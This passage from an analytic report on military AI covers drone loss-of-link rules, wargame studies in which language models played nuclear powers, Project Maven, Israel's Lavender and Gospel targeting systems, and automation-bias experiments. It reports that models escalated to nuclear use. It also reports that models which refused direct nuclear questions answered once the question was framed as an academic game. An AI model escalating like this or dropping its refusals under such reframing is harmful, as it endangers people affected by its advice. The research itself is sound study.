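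Scharre describes three rules designers could give an uncrewed vehicle for when it loses contact. Under the "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets nobody has approved. By this standard, a drone that locks on before losing its link is fail-safe, although it may still kill people its pilot would have spared. Abandoning the attack would be safer, but jamming would then defeat the drone, and the software is meant to overcome jamming.

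It is unknown how often these drones hit the wrong target. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that weapons working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, making it very difficult to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful. Published videos are a poor substitute because armies have little reason to publish their mistakes.

### War games and escalation

An unintended attack is most dangerous before a war has begun. Scharre notes that commanders can send a drone on patrol during a crisis because, unlike a missile, it can return. Sending out an armed autonomous drone could mean letting software decide whether to start the fighting. The consequences of a mistaken attack depend on how the other side's leaders interpret it, which researchers have tried to study with war games.

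Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) studied how autonomous systems could affect deterrence in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by the American research organisation RAND. They argued that deterrence, which has mostly involved people trying to understand other people, would now also involve people and machines interpreting each other, because machines would make some of the decisions. For example, a commander who pulls ships back to calm a crisis needs the enemy's software to recognise the withdrawal. The study recommended playing more war games and testing whether new weapons, and new ways of using them, could cause escalation.

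Wargames with human experts are expensive to repeat, so researchers began using language models as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over 14 days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

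The most detailed recent results come from Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

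In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
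| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear actions.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in scenarios without a deadline and lost all four games against the other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. In a safety test without a deadline, this model would have seemed the cautious one. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

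GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice without choosing it. In one game it had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the accident rule turned them into a full exchange. Limited escalation had brought the players so close to all-out war that one random accident was enough to start it. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

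### What simulated crises can't show

The games may produce escalation partly because of their rules. All of Payne's games ended with a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. In another experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which launching was always the best move, so a model that launched may simply have understood the rules. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine played once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Their behaviour in a game may therefore be a poor guide to the advice they would give a real commander.

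Researchers don't know what causes the escalation. League and Dawson (2026) reached that conclusion in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running their own game between two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute. The cause might be the Cold War writing in the training data, the instructions or the scenario. Identifying it matters because writing new instructions is much easier than producing a new model.

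Another problem arises when a language model also sets the result of each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that the model's wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the game. A crisis may escalate because the model acting as referee describes a minor clash as a massacre. Matlin thinks such games can help find faults in AI advisers but can't show that an adviser is safe.

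The games also can't show what human leaders would do. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But Payne had no people play the same 21 games, so nobody knows how many they would have ended peacefully. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that imitated human decisions well would miss how strange individual people can be. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes a more modest case for such experiments, as a supplement to history and studies of people.

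Governments say they have no plans to put a model in the position of the leaders in Payne's games. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents a test of how models answer nuclear policy questions, notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear decisions. The games are more relevant to a leader who asks a model for advice. They are much less relevant to flash wars, because Payne's players decided whether to escalate, whereas the danger Scharre describes begins when a weapon attacks something nobody told it to attack.

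### Could autonomy calm a crisis?

Autonomous weapons might also make escalation less likely. A crew that thinks a missile is coming must decide quickly whether to fire, because waiting could kill them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced this choice. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to protect, so its owners can program it to wait, even if that means it sometimes gets hit. If the enemy sinks it, there are no dead sailors to avenge. This is a strong argument for uncrewed vehicles that hold their fire, but not for letting them attack on their own. However, leaders may take greater risks with a ship that has no crew, for instance by sending it closer to an enemy's coast.

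AI advisers don't panic, but Payne's models had biases of their own. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly overestimated its opponents' restraint. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* presents the ability to produce ideas "without human bias or emotion" as an advantage of AI advisers, and stress probably did contribute to the false reports aboard the Vincennes. But Payne suggests that fear can also be useful, since it helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The models discussed nuclear weapons mostly as tools for achieving their goals.

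The best evidence that AI systems can avoid escalation comes from a game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. Over 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini escalated quickly in the same scenario. This was a single game, but it shows that escalation between AI systems is not inevitable and may depend heavily on which models are involved.

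Other RAND work has found that a single technology typically helps deterrence fail but is not the main cause. The risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen an older source of conflict. An autonomous drone that fires by mistake would probably do less harm between friendly countries than between two that already expect an attack.

Designers can also reduce the chance of an encounter going wrong. For example, a drone that keeps its distance makes a collision less likely whatever the other drone does. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game about American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles, run by the Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security, where Scharre works. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to do the same or broke its word.

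## AI-assisted target selection from Project Maven to Gaza (2017 to 2025)

The crews aboard the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries each had to judge one aircraft that seemed about to attack them. From 2017, armed forces began asking intelligence staff to review lists of possible targets that software had drawn up. These reviewers start from the software's conclusion rather than a dot on a radar screen, and they cannot radio a warning to a person on the list and wait for an answer. A reviewer's mistake may also never be discovered, whereas the loss of an airliner or a fighter jet is impossible to overlook.

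The time pressure also has a different cause. The Patriot crew had about a minute because they thought a missile was going to hit them. A suspected fighter asleep at home poses no such threat to the analyst, who could spend an hour on the case or wait for more evidence, though the suspect may move in the meantime. If an analyst has only 20 seconds, it is mainly because commanders want more names than their staff can check carefully.

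Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the legal duty to verify a target into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For a name on a list, the reviewer has to ask whether this kind of person is a lawful target, whether this person belongs to that group, and whether he is at the address. Software can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, it might correctly identify a fighter's phone after the fighter has given it to a cousin.

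### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Contractors trained computer-vision software on drone and satellite imagery to pick out people, vehicles and other objects. They also built a single display, which later became Maven Smart System, that combined the results with radar, text and other data. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its part in AI targeting, and the data company Palantir took its place.

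Much of what outsiders know about Maven's early use comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. Namir Shabibi drew on it for an investigation published jointly that November by the news site The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Errors this frequent at least remind users to check the software. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they probably failed elsewhere partly because conditions differed from those in the training footage (distribution shift).

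Software can also contribute to a deadly mistake when it works correctly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. Barakat later told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

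If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and somebody then misjudged who was in it. Without Maven, the commander might never have had to make that judgment. Better detection protects civilians only if people can identify the additional objects as reliably as the software finds them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the first two rows.

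| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On that basis, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from strikes becoming deadlier. A few very deadly strikes could account for those 19. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, but the increase was small enough that it could easily be chance. About nine of the first 64 strikes reportedly harmed civilians, and at the later rate, 13 or 14 would have.

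The increase in strikes is too large to be chance, but one would expect it both from a system meant to find more targets and speed up attacks and from looser rules. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Since the designation came about nine months before Maven, the "before" period mixes old and new rules, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the policy.

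The death counts are in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child in one strike in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019, alleging at least 18 civilians dead or wounded. Airwars' figures are probably closer to the truth, but they depend on what local people and media report. If that reporting improved after 2017, recorded deaths would have risen even if the strikes had not changed.

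To find out whether Maven made a difference, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with other strikes under the same rules in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses this information, which Shabibi accepts makes firm conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible". His more modest finding, that nobody has produced evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced civilian harm, is better supported than his headline.

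### Gospel and Lavender

Two days into Israel's war in Gaza in October 2023, Herzi Halevi, then head of the military, told the cabinet that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By 10 November, the army had announced attacks on 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

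Two software systems helped supply the targets. According to IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps analysts build target profiles of buildings and other fixed sites, and Lavender does the same for people. Both are decision-support systems, and neither fires weapons. A third system, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom Lavender had marked and signalled when they entered their family homes.

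The Israeli military has not published Lavender's design. The best technical description comes from the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who relied partly on investigative journalism. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they explain that the software combines data such as phone locations, payments, video footage and family ties. It starts with a small number of people whom intelligence staff have confirmed as militants, while everybody else in Gaza is unlabelled. The software identifies what the confirmed militants have in common and scores each person from 1 to 100 on how closely they match that pattern. Somebody then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

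The software can misidentify civilians who behave like militants. A militant's brother, for example, may visit the same houses and call the same numbers. The training examples can also cause errors. Fortune (2024) relays a claim that they included some civil defence workers, and software trained on such examples will tend to give other rescue workers high scores. These errors would fall repeatedly on the same kinds of civilian rather than at random, so a reviewer who approved one would probably approve the next for the same reason.

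The threshold matters as much as the data. When an officer lowers it, the software immediately lists more names, even though nobody in Gaza has changed their behavior. The added people are also harder for the software to distinguish from civilians than those already listed.

### The dispute over human review

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine with the Hebrew news site Local Call, is based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. Abraham reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence, although the army knew that about 10 per cent of the marks were errors. One officer recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly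 to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied much of this. In a June 2024 statement, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) described its tools as support for intelligence analysis and objected to media claims that the tools selected targets autonomously. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Conversation quotes an IDF rule that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

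A rule about what analysts must do does not show how long they took. But the 20-second figure came from one officer, describing their own practice during a few weeks early in the war. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and the military has released no logs of review times. The accounts of six people with first-hand knowledge make hurried review credible, but they do not establish how common it was or how long it lasted.

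Later reporting focused more on the people who set the software's limits. An Israeli intelligence official told the Washington Post that Gospel and the other tools did not make decisions autonomously, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Washington Post's investigation, which NZ Herald republished, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. In it, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that the military appeared to have become willing to accept more civilian deaths per strike. An officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure from above: "Whatever is possible, bomb it." Review may still have been hurried, but these accounts suggest that commanders wanted the speed.

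Commanders may also have fixed in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines reports that the limits were 15 to 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. Exceeding them reportedly required approval from a higher level. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had also used a fixed number above which a strike needed further approval, although Sylvia judges that Western militaries tolerated far fewer deaths. With a fixed limit, a reviewer checks whether the estimated civilian deaths are below it and no longer has to weigh them against the military value of that particular target.

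Automation bias does not fully explain what Abraham's sources described. According to Ynetnews, intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, concluded that 90 per cent were right, and approved the system for wide use. If so, the army had an estimate of the error rate and accepted it. An analyst who spent 20 seconds per name may have been following orders rather than trusting the machine too much. In that case, training analysts to be more sceptical would change little. Sylvia suspects a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue, which is more plausible than any one of these alone.

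The sample may have understated Lavender's errors. If the staff checked Lavender's marks against the same phone data and payment records that the software had used, they would often have repeated its mistakes. The result would also apply only to the threshold in force at the time, and would overstate accuracy once somebody lowered it. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If the army stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants, as Abraham reported, it had limited means of discovering errors afterwards.

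### How long would a careful review take?

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,167 hours. The table shows how long the checks would take a team of 20 analysts who each work ten hours a day. Its last row assumes that an analyst spends eight hours on each person and goes through the raw intelligence properly.

| Time per name | Total hours | Time for 20 analysts |
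| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 206 | About 1 day |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | About 31 days |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | About 4 years |

The army was large enough to spend ten minutes reviewing each name on the list. This would have delayed the first strikes or required more analysts, and that choice was up to commanders. They also did not have to finish reviewing the whole list before strikes began. The 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, which include buildings, average about 429 a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 71 hours a day, or seven analysts on ten-hour shifts.

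An Israeli intelligence officer said human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. That is true if review means fully investigating every name. Ten minutes is enough to look at a photograph, a recent location and one or two independent reports, but not to establish someone's role in an organisation. An analyst who found a doubtful case would need much longer, as well as permission to leave it unapproved.

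### Why good software can produce many wrong names

A classifier can be right about almost everybody and still produce a list on which many of the names are wrong. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one million people live in an area and 30,000 of them are fighters. The software finds 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everybody else:

fighters flagged = 0.95 × 30,000 = 28,500

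others flagged = 0.01 × 970,000 = 9,700

The list has 38,200 names, and 9,700 of them (25 per cent) are non-fighters, even though the software classified 98.9 per cent of the population correctly. Non-fighters outnumber fighters 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among them puts thousands on the list. To reduce their share of the list to 10 per cent, the software would have to flag no more than about one non-fighter in 300.

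An officer who hears that a system is "99 per cent accurate" should therefore ask what the percentage refers to. The person reviewing the list needs to know what share of the flags are wrong. The 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender seems to be that share, since it came from a sample of the software's predictions. If that rate was correct and applied to all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

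Changing the threshold has a large effect. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the error rates in all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters found | Non-fighters wrongly flagged | Names on the list | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80% (24,000) | 0.1% (970) | 24,970 | 4% |
| Medium | 95% (28,500) | 1% (9,700) | 38,200 | 25% |
| Low | 99% (29,700) | 5% (48,500) | 78,200 | 62% |

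Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 13,230 names, two thirds of which are wrong. An average for the whole list hides this, so a commander who asks for more targets after using up the best ones might still believe that 75 per cent of the list is right while attacking mostly civilians. Sylvia likewise warns, in general terms, that a low threshold could amount to an indiscriminate campaign against a population.

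The list also becomes less accurate as fighters become rarer, even if the software stays the same. If only 15,000 of the million people were fighters, the medium threshold would flag 14,250 fighters and 9,850 others, so 41 per cent of the list would be wrong. An army that tested the software in an area with many fighters and then used it in a district with fewer of them would get a higher share of errors than the test showed.

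Checking that each target is male would remove some of these errors. If half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged people were women or girls and the reviewer caught them all, 4,850 men and boys would stay on the list by mistake, or about 15 per cent of the remaining names. If the software had flagged mostly men, the check would remove fewer errors. To catch the rest, the reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes a fighter from a man who resembles one, preferably from a source the software did not use.

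### Restraint when every strike is lawful

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli scholars of international law, argue that target-selection software could make war far more destructive even if it made no mistakes and every name on its list was a lawful target. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the argument.

The law of war prohibits some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, but it never obliges an army to attack a lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes because commanders have moral objections or see no advantage in an attack, and sometimes because the army can't find the targets or prepare the strikes. Software removes much of this limit on capacity. In Shereshevsky's example, a human team identifies 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day,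 which comes to 18,250 a year. Removing the limit on capacity matters most where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical reasons for restraint are already weak there.

The rule of proportionality does not prevent this, because it applies to one attack at a time. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If each strike passes this test and kills one civilian on average, 100 strikes would kill 100 civilians and 18,250 strikes would kill 18,250. Even if the software halved the deaths per strike, more than 9,000 civilians would still die. No reviewer would have approved an unlawful strike, and none would have been responsible for adding up the total deaths.

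Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. Lawyers could presume an attack unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or states could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that the defending side might hide more of its forces among civilians to exploit the stricter limit.

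The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky also says. A shortage of targets limits an army only if it has bombs and aircraft to spare. Lawful targets can also run out, and an army that destroys its enemy's forces sooner might end the war sooner. In Gaza, Halevi's answer to Netanyahu suggests that a shortage of approved targets did limit the bombing in the first days. But Netanyahu, as Ben Daniel quotes him, replied "I don't care about targets" and demanded that he bring down buildings. Ben Daniel concludes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The same exchange can support the opposite conclusion, that a government this determined would have bombed heavily with or without a list of targets. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army without such software would have caused less destruction.

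### The case that AI makes targeting more precise

People make terrible targeting errors without AI, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. A fair judgement of AI must therefore compare it with what tired analysts would have done with the same information. An International Committee of the Red Cross publication records the argument that decision-support systems could help armies obey the law and reduce the risk to civilians by analysing more information more quickly.

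Sylvia explains how this could work at each stage. Software that sorts raw data doesn't get tired and can find a report that an analyst would have missed, including one showing that a target is a civilian. When the software estimates how likely an identification is to be correct, a commander can require a high probability and confirmation from another kind of source. Planning software could quickly show how many people different bombs or times of day would put at risk, which might lead the commander to choose a smaller bomb, wait, or cancel the strike. If somebody looks for mistakes after the attack, analysts could feed the confirmed ones back into the software.

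All of this is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but published no supporting data. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, also without giving figures. The sample that put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent is the closest thing to a measurement, but nobody has published a comparable figure for human analysts. Lavender was an improvement if analysts would have been wrong about 20 per cent of the names, but much worse if they would have been wrong about only 2 per cent.

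Sylvia judges that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it. He had no access to the systems and says the facts remain contentious, but the number of strikes supports the claim that targeting grew and sped up. Accurate bombing doesn't refute him, because a guided bomb that hits the intended house can also kill the neighbours, or a family whose son the software mistook for somebody else. Total harm can rise even as each strike becomes more precise. Ben Daniel points to an earlier period when Israeli bombs became more accurate but killed more people who were not the intended targets, which he attributes to greater willingness to use them.

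A useful test would give two groups of analysts the same intelligence and the same amount of time, but give only one group the software. It would use cases where the truth is known and count both the civilians each group wrongly approved as targets and the fighters it missed. An army could do this with old cases without putting anyone at risk. The Pentagon made Maven Smart System a permanent programme in March 2026 without waiting for published results of this kind, and the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether people defer to the software, and an experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no automation bias.

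## Experiments on whether soldiers trust AI advice too much (2022 to 2026)

To test whether people trust an AI adviser too much, researchers give them advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow the wrong advice, which is called a commission error. They also need to count how often people reject good advice, because someone who ignored the AI completely would never make a commission error. Since 2022, such tests on officer cadets, military personnel and civilians have had mixed results. Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human intelligence officers, and AI labels made no measurable difference to Australian cadets. American civilians deciding on simulated drone strikes usually deferred to a robot whose advice was random.

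### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment, run in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, which hid some of the aircraft's features. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right about half the time, whatever the description.

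People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. "Background" combines what people knew and had heard about AI with whether they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are aware of its limits.

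The differences are only a few percentage points, and the estimates for the top of the scale are based on few people, since three quarters of the volunteers scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9. The figures also count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The results for people who had done badly in practice are more useful. About half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice were corrections among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them choose when to listen, which is closer to calibrated trust than simply listening less.

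It is also doubtful that these volunteers trusted the AI too much. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. The survey had told them that the AI was extensively tested and trained, so anyone who was guessing had good reason to follow its advice. Because the advice was right at random, it contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. A guesser who always deferred would therefore have changed about 50 per cent of their answers. Across all kinds of advice, the volunteers changed 23 per cent. Given what they had been told, many of them deferred too little.

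Participants followed a human adviser more often than an algorithm when the adviser had extensive training, but followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was still in training. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### West Point cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

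The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easy trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These rates understate how easily both groups were misled, because the advice was right in about half of those trials. When Kahn and colleagues ran a statistical model on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and opinions of AI, both rates roughly doubled. The third and fourth rows of the table are estimates that assume an even split between right and wrong advice.

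| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Trials with wrong advice, estimated | 258 | 796 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The same rate in the adjusted model | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

By either measure, the cadets made less than half as many of these errors as the civilians. The gap is probably not due to chance, although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

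In the last row, both groups appear to have rejected good advice equally often, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals don't fit. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and 44 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, that makes about 520 trials with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many people whose first answer was right and matched the AI's, so they had nothing to change.

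The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, correct advice contradicted them in about 59 trials, and they kept their first answer in about 30 of those, or half. The civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, so on the same assumption correct advice contradicted them in about 382 trials, and they kept their first answer in about 304, or 80 per cent. By this estimate, the cadets were better at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice. The percentages are approximate because people may have improved after the practice rounds, but both groups still seem to have rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice.

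### How much of the gap is military?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better judges of its advice, though they accept that their experiment cannot prove it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained as when it was described as still learning, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This result supports the suggestion, because officers should pay attention to how well a system has been tested. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

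But the civilians and cadets took the test three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI and most people still know little about it. That is true of the task, but the argument is less convincing for trust in AI. By 2025 the cadets had had more than two years to see chatbots make confident mistakes, while most of the civilians answered before they had seen a chatbot do so. Testing a new group of civilians in 2025 would have settled whether the gap mattered.

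The practice scores are a bigger problem. A civilian group scored 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so it had hardly learned the task or was not trying very hard. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer to the computer's. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill poorly, since nearly one guesser in five would get four or more right. Some of the cadets' resistance to wrong advice may therefore reflect skill or effort at identifying aircraft. This would still be encouraging for an army, because aircraft recognition is easier to teach than a general attitude to AI.

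AI background had no significant effect in the statistical model, which weakens the idea that AI education protected the cadets. West Point also selects its students, and 236 of the 529 cadets invited chose to finish the survey. They received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks for doing so. None of them had yet served as an officer.

The test also covered only commission errors. Participants could not make omission errors, because the survey showed them every aircraft and the adviser never had to raise an alert. The results are therefore little evidence about mistakes like that of the Gettysburg's crew, who relied on faulty equipment to mark friendly jets. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong labels might still overlook a vehicle that the software never labelled.

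### Intelligence from an officer or from a machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The researchers recreated the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting, according to the abstract that the security researcher Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

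Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says participants might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who is accountable for its mistakes.

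Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed that soldiers will defer to AI and seldom tested that assumption, while ignoring research on people's reluctance to trust machines when the stakes are high. That criticism is fair. An experiment with two thousand military personnel and a realistic interface is much better evidence than an assumption, though Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

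A preference for human officers does not show that people checked the AI's recommendations well. In an invented example, participants approve 70 per cent of the strikes an officer recommends and 60 per cent of those the software recommends. The experimenters would correctly report a preference for the officer, but if only 40 per cent of each source's recommendations are sound, participants are approving too many strikes from both. The comparison measures how much the source of a recommendation affects approval, not whether people trust both sources too much. The preference might also be sensible, if officers have information about a target that the software lacks.

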